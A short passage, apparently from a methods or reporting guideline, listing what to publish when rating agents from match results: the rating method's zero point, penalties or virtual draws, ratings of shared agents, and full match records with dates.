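- **The rating method:** the zero point, any penalty or virtual draws, and the ratings of shared agents in each pool.
- **The match records:** the result and date of every match, so that others can reweight or refit them, and working copies of the counterparties where possible.
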